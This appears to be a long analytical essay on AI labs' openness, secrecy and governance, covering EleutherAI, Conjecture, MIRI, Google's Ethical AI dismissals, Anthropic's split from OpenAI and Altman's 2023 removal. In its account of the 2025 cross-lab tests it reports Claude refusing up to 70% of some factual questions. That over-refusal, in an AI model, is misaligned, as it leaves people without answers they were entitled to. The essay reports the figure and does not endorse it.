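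Leahy said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* that convincing machine-written content would get cheaper whatever EleutherAI did. He said the group could therefore have the most influence by giving academics access.

EleutherAI's argument that others would copy GPT-3 anyway was half right. Companies in China, South Korea and elsewhere did build similar models quickly. But EleutherAI also wrote that if random volunteers could do it, just about anyone could, and its volunteers never did. After 19 months, partly because of a chip shortage, they had a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3. A malicious group without much money would have had the same trouble, so a free download makes a real difference to such a group.

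The safety benefits took time to appear. Researchers elsewhere used GPT-J in a well-known study of how models store facts and how to edit those facts. EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B on request so that people could study how a model learns, but it received "zero serious requests". It had more success in December 2022 with Pythia, a set of smaller models it built for this purpose. Two papers cited Pythia within a week.

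The anonymous critics think EleutherAI did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. They note that CoreWeave used EleutherAI's models to sell a commercial service, and that the start-up Stability AI recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's Discord server. Stability AI later released the image generator Stable Diffusion.

### Conjecture

Leahy and Black founded Conjecture in London with Gabriel Alfour in late 2021. The venture-backed company planned to work on alignment and keep its research private by default. A reader of the launch announcement, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, asked whether this was a change of mind. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything, but that it had struggled to contain risky ideas in such an open community. "You can't undo the spreading of information," he wrote. He argued that keeping research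 private by default gave people time to think, and that they could still publish afterwards.

Money and organization mattered too. In its history of the period, EleutherAI cheerfully explains that people won't do boring work unless someone pays them. The founders left without any public quarrel and kept helping to run EleutherAI for a while, so Conjecture was closer to a spin-off than a breakaway group. Their departure still hurt EleutherAI. Gao and Ben Wang, who had trained GPT-J, went to OpenAI, whose work they had been copying, and others went to Stability AI. The members who stayed sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning its revival, and it became a nonprofit research institute with paid staff in early 2023.

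Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classified every project as secret, private or public. It was meant to limit the spread of ideas that could speed up AGI, such as a faster way to train models. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people had a 95% chance of keeping its secrets, the chance that all of them would was only 21%. Each secret project therefore had a written list of everyone who knew about it, and its members could tell other colleagues only that they were working on something secret. Conjecture would immediately dismiss anyone, including its leaders, who leaked on purpose.

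Conjecture's secrecy policy was a serious attempt at a hard problem, but it gave Leahy a lot of power. He could see every secret project and would decide whether a leak was deliberate. The founders also intended to keep control of the board, preferably forever. The policy did provide for trusted outsiders to review a private project before publication. Anonymous critics argued that employees who couldn't see most of the company's work couldn't tell whether it was making AI more dangerous. They also complained that Conjecture withheld too much of its later research plan for anyone to evaluate it, and that Leahy had more than once changed his mind about releasing models.

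Conjecture called this "a hit piece" and said the critics had drawn on outdated documents leaked from a confidential discussion with funders. Readers can't check the critics' private sources, but the complaint about concentrated power doesn't depend on them, because the policy is public. Leahy ran the company until 2026 and now works for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

### MIRI's private research

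MIRI had adopted almost the same rule in November 2018. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, as writing that most results would "remain internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Soares feared that a better understanding of how minds work would also help people build more powerful AI. He also wanted researchers to follow ideas without worrying about whether they would be safe to publish.

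Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision to withhold was useful, "if only so that it generates data" about what happens when an organization does this. MIRI also withheld research, but it kept most of the data about the effects private.

Under the policy, other researchers couldn't point out mistakes in the work MIRI withheld, and donors had to trust MIRI's own opinion of its progress. Jessica Taylor later complained that even some MIRI staff didn't know what their colleagues were doing. MIRI also had to recruit people for work it wouldn't describe in full. Its *2018 update*, which announced the policy, was partly an appeal for software engineers to join.

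It is harder to show that secrecy hurt recruitment. MIRI said in *2018 in review* (2019) that its efforts were increasingly paying off. It had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, and thought it would most likely reach six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But MIRI was reporting on itself only a few months into the policy, and it could not count people who never applied.

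In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that its main private project had largely failed. Soares explained that MIRI had been looking for a new foundation for AI that people could align, without depending on the usual methods of machine learning. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong.

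MIRI deserves credit for admitting that its secret research failed. The failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since most ambitious research fails and outside critics might not have saved it. But critics might have found the flaw sooner, and other researchers could have learned from the attempt. The loss is greater because Soares is unsure why the research failed, and a published record might have let someone else work it out.

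### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

MIRI's researchers knew that their employer might keep their work private. At Google, however, two researchers in AI ethics, a field that focuses on harms such as discrimination, lost their jobs after a dispute over a paper.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In 2020 they and outside colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand what they write. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what exactly they had objected to, and said that if Google did not tell her, she would arrange a date to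 leave. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had told colleagues to stop working on diversity documents because they made no difference. Gebru said that she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her for criticizing its research and its treatment of minorities. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers only for sensitive information, never for whether they cited enough literature.

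Google had a fair point about the missing citations, but authors usually fix that by adding them. Gebru's departure was an expulsion because she had offered to leave at a later date if the two sides couldn't agree, and Google picked the date without negotiating.

Mitchell publicly protested Gebru's dismissal and said that racism and sexism seemed to have fuelled it. She then used a program to search her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Copying such files could get someone fired at many companies, so the stated reason may be true. But the firing also removed one of Google's most outspoken internal critics, and Google never published its evidence.

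Exactly a year after her own dismissal, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, so that researchers could study AI's harms without needing a technology company's approval. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

Nobody could have used the paper to build a weapon or a better model, so the usual arguments for secrecy didn't apply. Google was judging criticism of a technology it was investing in, much as Yudkowsky had moderated arguments on LessWrong in which he had a stake. Unlike in the LessWrong case, the authors could publish elsewhere. The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

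### Where the developers stand now

OpenAI became much more secretive after GPT-3. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because withholding the details served both. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

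In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best. Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tried to retrain the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result added little to what people could already do with other open models. OpenAI had used much the same reasoning when it released the full GPT-2. It still keeps the weights of its strongest models private.

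Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, and in May 2025 it tightened security to make them harder to steal. But it publishes a good deal of safety research, and that same month it helped release free tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Outsiders use these tools on other companies' open-weight models because they don't have access to Claude's weights.

Alibaba and other Chinese developers also released strong open-weight models in 2025. Meta had been the best-known American defender of releasing model weights, but that July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

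EleutherAI has 15 full-time and part-time staff in 2026 and works on safeguards for open models that survive retraining. In 2025 its researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had. But it could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so the method protects much less against a user who already has the right documents.

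## Why the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now run much the same business. Both sell access to their best models while keeping the weights private, and both plan to sell shares on the stock market. Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020. Dario Amodei was its vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela was its vice-president of safety and policy. Daniela later said that seven people moved over together. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least eleven had moved by June 2021.

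The usual explanation is that the founders cared more about safety and OpenAI cared more about selling products. Dario Amodei now says he left because he couldn't trust OpenAI's leaders. The most detailed reporting also describes years of fighting over power and credit, much of which had little to do with safety.

### Quarrels before the money

The fullest chronology is Keach Hagey's investigation for the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026, which To Vima republished. Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders but didn't name most of them, so readers can't tell which side supplied which story.

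The disagreements began in early 2016 in a San Francisco group house, where Dario and Daniela Amodei lived with Daniela's fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Greg Brockman, who knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe, used to visit. One day he argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky didn't think it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions. Dario said it would be better to tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as how fast AI was advancing.

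Brockman concluded that they wanted to keep information from the public, and he later saw the argument as a core difference between the two companies. The companies' later behaviour doesn't fit this view very well. Dario became one of the most outspoken people in public on what AI might do to society, while OpenAI stopped publishing basic facts about its models.

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI by mid-2016. In 2017 Elon Musk, then its main funder, asked Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. OpenAI then fired between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, one by one, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Dario thought this was needlessly cruel.

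That autumn an adviser Dario had hired proposed that OpenAI help AI companies, and eventually governments, coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Dario asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the world order. Dario thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

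Accounts differ on how serious this plan was. Hagey writes that people briefly discussed the idea. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found that executives grew more excited about the plan and discussed it with at least one potential donor. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, told them that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country had to pay because refusing would be dangerous. Brockman says he wasn't serious. Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, so he isn't neutral either, but Farrow and Marantz also cite documents from the time, and the discussion with a potential donor suggests the plan was more than a joke. OpenAI dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

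Musk left in early 2018, and Altman took over the leadership. Altman and Dario agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the firings. Dario said he would stay if Altman promised that the two wouldn't be in charge, and Altman promised. Then, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

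Altman could technically keep both promises, since people can have the power to dismiss a chief executive without running the company themselves. But Dario would have wanted to know about the arrangement. All three men confirmed to Farrow and Marantz that it existed, though Altman disputed their description of it. Brockman called it informal and said Altman had insisted on it for purely altruistic reasons. The complaint is one of the best-supported about Altman's candour from those years because it doesn't depend on the Amodeis' word.

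The next fight was over whether Brockman could join the language model project, which Daniela led with Alec Radford. Radford had done the work behind OpenAI's first GPT model. Dario, then research director, didn't want Brockman involved at all. Altman lobbied for Brockman, and Daniela offered to step down rather than let him join. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences had been used in the argument. Altman and Brockman gave in.

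The Amodeis won this fight, and nothing in Hagey's account of it concerns safety. The account is the best single piece of evidence for the view that the two sides were struggling over territory.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's billion

OpenAI still needed far more money than donors would give. On 11 March 2019, it announced a capped-profit company that would employ most of the staff and could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

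TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after making $1 billion, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up like any other start-up. Karnofsky, by then an OpenAI director and Daniela's husband, thought the new structure badly undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that a dissenting vote might prompt someone to investigate, and the minutes list Karnofsky as abstaining. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

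The March announcement said OpenAI would focus on "developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. On 22 July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercializing technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI (2019) said the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean changing its focus. But in June 2020 it launched a product, an API that sold access to GPT-3.

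This big change in fifteen months is the strongest evidence that the founders left because of commercialization. Early reports gave this explanation. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) linked the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment. The Information wrote in 2023 that Dario and others had thought OpenAI was commercializing its technology too quickly.

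In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Dario said it was false that he and his colleagues left because they disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialization. They had built GPT-3 and he had helped to commercialize it, which is a good reason to doubt that he objected to selling AI on principle.

But the Microsoft deal did damage Dario's trust in Altman. OpenAI's charter promised that if another careful, like-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal, with this promise at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Dario found a new clause that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By his account, Altman denied the clause was there, so Dario read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it directly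 to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

"Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Dario recalled. He was exaggerating, because the charter made other promises too, but this promise was OpenAI's main plan for avoiding a race, and a veto could have made much of it worthless. If Dario's account is accurate, he can truthfully say that he accepted a deal with Microsoft and still blame Altman for how this deal came about.

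### The last year at OpenAI

Dario also thought he wasn't getting enough credit. According to Hagey, he complained that Altman played down his role, and he was annoyed when Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast, because Dario had contributed more to it than Brockman had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and he was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about.

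In November 2019 Altman told the board by email that Dario would become vice-president of research. Dario would report directly to Altman and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Chief executives don't normally need to put such things in writing to a board, and the email is better evidence of how bad things had become than anyone's later memories.

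A few months later Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him by getting colleagues to send the board negative feedback. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him. Farrow and Marantz tell nearly the same story, but they drew on Dario's notes, and Hagey may also have heard it from the Amodeis' side. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he remembered it somewhat differently and had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

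By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to review one another. Brockman wrote a long review accusing Daniela of abusing her power by inventing bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman read it first and called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. It is the closest thing to an account of his side from that time. The complaint may have been justified, but an engineer in a hurry can mistake a reasonable check for bureaucracy, and Hagey doesn't report which processes he meant.

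Late that year a group formed around Dario to start a new company, and Daniela led the exit negotiations with the lawyers. Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said that if he stayed, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

In his final weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo about two kinds of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is important because it dates from the split and describes what a laboratory should do. It also fits his later claim that he wasn't against selling things. But nobody could hold a company to this ratio, because 75% might refer to staff, money,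 computing power or good intentions.

### What the founders said then and now

Both sides were polite in public. In a statement on 29 December, OpenAI (2020) said the new project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Altman wished the founders well, and Dario had told colleagues that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding the following May without mentioning a quarrel. It planned to make large models more reliable and easier to understand and steer. It expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term".

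The founders' explanations became more pointed over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), the siblings said they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" on combining larger models with safety, in an organization that made every decision with that bet in mind. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario said he had wanted to build a more trusted model. A year later, clearly referring to OpenAI without naming it, he told Lex Fridman that safety shouldn't just be "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

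In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that the two sides did disagree over safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave." He noted that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it is very hard to stay after seeing "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty" and deciding that people's values aren't what they claim.

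By then Dario had a commercial reason to call OpenAI dishonest. Anthropic was presenting itself as the trustworthy choice, which its staff privately called the "healthy alternative" strategy, and Dario had told colleagues that OpenAI and other rivals were like tobacco companies. But he didn't make up the complaint for commercial reasons. He had written in his notes on OpenAI, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Sutskever, who was never a close friend of his and stayed at OpenAI, came to a similar conclusion. The politeness of 2020 isn't good evidence that they parted happily, because OpenAI's usual exit terms banned criticism and lawyers had negotiated this exit.

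Altman rejects the charge. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also had a reasonable defense of selling products. When Dario left, Mira Murati, who was taking charge of research and products, said that putting models carefully into products let the company gain experience with safe deployment. Anthropic later adopted much the same approach, which suggests either that OpenAI was right about this or that the pressure to sell is very hard to resist.

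Distrust explains the departure best. The Amodeis had kept Brockman off the language project, and Dario had won his promotion, so people who mainly wanted power had reason to stay and keep fighting. They also got a written concession on publicity and still left. Their concern about safety made the distrust matter more, since someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone can't overlook a boss who denies a contract's terms. Rivalry explains some of the rest, especially Dario's refusal to work with Brockman. Money explains little. Fortune put the seven co-founders' combined wealth at $200 billion in October 2026, but in 2020 they were leaving the leading company for one with no product.

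### Did a second laboratory speed up the race?

Critics think the founders made things worse, whatever their reasons for leaving. If a race between careless companies is dangerous, another very capable company makes it more dangerous by giving every competitor a reason to hurry. The founders had also done a great deal to start the race. Dario's team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and for GPT-3 he reportedly pushed to use all 10,000 processors in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues wanted to increase the scale gradually. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders published a paper showing that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power, so rivals who read it knew what to invest in.

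The founders reply, as EleutherAI did, that safety research needs large models. In 2022 Dario gave the example of adding two three-digit numbers. A model with 5 billion parameters always got it wrong, while one with 100 billion got it right 70% or 80% of the time. If dangerous abilities appear as suddenly, people who study only small models won't anticipate them.

This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to large models, but a weaker one for starting a company, because researchers can also study models that somebody else has built. To justify starting one, the founders need another argument, which Dario calls the "race to the top". A company that behaves well and succeeds in the market will attract customers and staff, so its rivals will copy it. He thinks this changes rivals' behaviour far more than arguing with them would, even from inside their companies. But it works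 only if the company's models are good enough to compete.

In 2022 he said Anthropic needed models "reasonably close to state of the art", but shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other organizations had.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The public got Claude in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. Anthropic gave up a real advantage by waiting, since OpenAI became a household name in those months. But the delay may not have slowed anyone else down. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up the race even before it released Claude.

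The evidence that Anthropic influenced safety practices is stronger. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous, and promised to pause training if the precautions fell behind. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. Dario has cited the policy as an example of the race to the top, according to The Decoder. The timing fits, but copying a document takes fairly little effort, and Anthropic can't take all the credit because the British government had also asked companies for safety policies before its own summit in November 2023.

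In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better on many tests. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests, whereas its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Both companies published results that embarrassed them, despite the hostility between their leaders. But outside testers could have found many of the same problems, so the exercise doesn't show that the world needed a second company like OpenAI.

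On the whole, critics have the better case about speed. The founders can point to real improvements in what companies publish and test, but it is much harder to show that these were worth the extra competition. By June 2026 Dario was saying that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality" and planning for its computing power to grow tenfold each year. That is the racing ahead he had warned against in 2022. He put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10% to 25% and said Anthropic lowers it on balance, a claim that nobody outside the company, and probably nobody inside it, can check.

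### How Anthropic has kept to its founding aims

Anthropic didn't put research ahead of products for long. When it raised more money in 2023, it was already promising to improve its API and chat products. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, to $30 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). Dario argues that selling mostly to businesses suits the company's values, because businesses pay for useful work, while consumer products tend to reward addiction. That may be true, but his argument assumes that Anthropic is a commercial company. According to Fortune (2026), he admitted in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder.

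That month Anthropic also weakened its best-known promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Under the new version, it will consider a delay if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange it promised regular public reports on the risks. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while others went ahead. He may well be right, but this was just as true in 2023, and the promise was valuable mainly because it didn't depend on what competitors did. The change also undercuts the race to the top, since rivals can just as easily copy a weaker commitment.

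Two weeks earlier Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, had resigned with a public letter. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at the company. He described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he didn't accuse anyone of anything specific. The letter is evidence that someone in a good position to judge thought the pressure was affecting what people did. It doesn't prove that Anthropic had abandoned safety, or show that he left over the change in policy.

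There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic stopped providing its models in China, which Dario said cost it several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of its revenue. In April 2026 it held back Mythos, a model that was extremely good at finding security flaws, and worked with cybersecurity companies to fix the flaws first. Mythos found 271 new vulnerabilities in Firefox alone. Dario said withholding it had hurt Anthropic commercially. The decision is a lot like the one he and his colleagues made about GPT-2 in 2019, except that Mythos was clearly dangerous.

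Anthropic was willing to work with the US military, but its terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that it drop these limits, and Anthropic refused. The government then barred it from Pentagon business, and Anthropic sued. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, observed that Dario has not behaved as technology executives usually do when they want favours from the Trump administration. In October 2026, according to Fortune, the company listed the feud, the end of humanity and Dario's reputation among the risks to investors in its planned share sale.

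A company that cared only about money would probably have given way. But Anthropic was defending two limits on military work, which won't much reassure people who think a safety laboratory shouldn't do such work at all.

The dispute also revived the quarrel between Dario and Altman. As Anthropic was losing its Pentagon business, Altman announced a deal for OpenAI to do classified work there. He said it included similar limits, and later admitted that OpenAI had rushed it. In a message to his staff, Dario called OpenAI "mendacious" and said he had often seen this pattern of behaviour from Altman. He apologized for the message's tone after it leaked.

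## The removal of Sam Altman and the departures that followed

Ilya Sutskever stayed at OpenAI when the Amodeis left, but he came to distrust Sam Altman too. On 17 November 2023 he and three other directors fired Altman, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. Much of the evidence about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which nearly everyone involved testified under oath. The jury found that Musk had sued too late.

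The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman ran the company, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Investors had no vote, so any four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

### The directors' case

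The board's job was to make sure OpenAI put its mission ahead of profit, but the independent directors had other jobs and depended on Altman for most of what they knew about the company. They came to think that he left out or misstated so much that they couldn't supervise him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" for his removal and that the pattern of behaviour involved his candour and his resistance to oversight.

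McCauley's deposition has the most specific list of complaints. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, reproduces an exchange in which a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had mattered:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He didn't disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
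- He didn't tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He misrepresented the legal department as having said that GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, didn't need safety review.

She was agreeing to a lawyer's wording, which is weaker evidence than an account in her own words. But Toner described several episodes herself. She learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. D'Angelo learned of a possible conflict of interest at a dinner, when other guests asked him how OpenAI's start-up fund worked. The directors then discovered that Altman owned the fund, although he sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI.

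In April 2023 Altman had also emailed the board to say that D'Angelo should probably step down, because Quora's chatbot app, Poe, created a conflict of interest. The directors had already agreed that the conflict would be too great only if a company trained its own advanced models, which Quora wasn't doing. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started supervising them more actively. Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman whom he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea when three directors objected.

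Any one of these could have an innocent explanation. ChatGPT, for instance, was a chat interface for technology OpenAI already sold, and few people there expected it to become so popular. But the board was there to act if OpenAI built something really dangerous, and it would have to rely on the chief executive to tell it when that happened. Directors who have learned about minor matters by accident have good reason to worry about relying on him.

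### Sutskever's memo and the case against the directors

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, which *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." Three directors left during 2023, which made this possible. After he shared his concerns with the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

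Sutskever put together a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he was worried about leaks and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots and many of the accusations came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. The memo said that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, a claim Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. It also said that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Sutskever checked neither claim with Lightcap or Brockman, and he never asked OpenAI's lawyer Jason Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo incident. Asked why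 he hadn't talked to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He told the lawyers he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

This is a bad way to build a case for firing somebody, but it doesn't show that the case was false. Murati had written down some of her complaints on 30 September 2022, more than a year before the firing, and apparently gave them to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. She later repeated the main charges under oath. Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "not always". She also said that he had undermined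 her and set executives against one another, and that he had told her, wrongly as she understood it, that the lawyers had cleared OpenAI to skip a safety step. Toner's complaints about the start-up fund, ChatGPT and D'Angelo didn't depend on Murati.

The objections to how the directors acted are harder to answer. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the board never let Altman or Brockman give their side, didn't pull their personnel files, and took no advice from Microsoft or other investors. The directors may have kept the plan secret because they feared Altman would rally support if warned, but they could still have interviewed more of the witnesses Sutskever suggested. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. At the trial he added that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't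 very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

OpenAI's lawyer also suggested that Toner wasn't neutral. She had once worked for Open Philanthropy, whose former leader Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her. These ties are a reason to examine her judgement closely, but they can't explain why Sutskever, who didn't want to help Anthropic, also voted to remove Altman.

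### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the changes on Friday, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company in protest.

The board seems to have had no plan for what came next. Sutskever hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied, in even more direct terms, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's charter gives her view some support, since it puts humanity's interests ahead of the company's. Sutskever said he could imagine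 agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

Over the weekend, most likely on Saturday, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The Anthropic side was excited but raised practical obstacles, which he couldn't recall, and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner's own testimony was less enthusiastic. The board had also discussed making Dario chief executive, and she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options."

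The deal would have reversed the 2020 split and put Dario in charge of the company he had left. It also looked terrible, because OpenAI's staff had just lost their chief executive without a proper explanation and the directors were considering handing them to a competitor.

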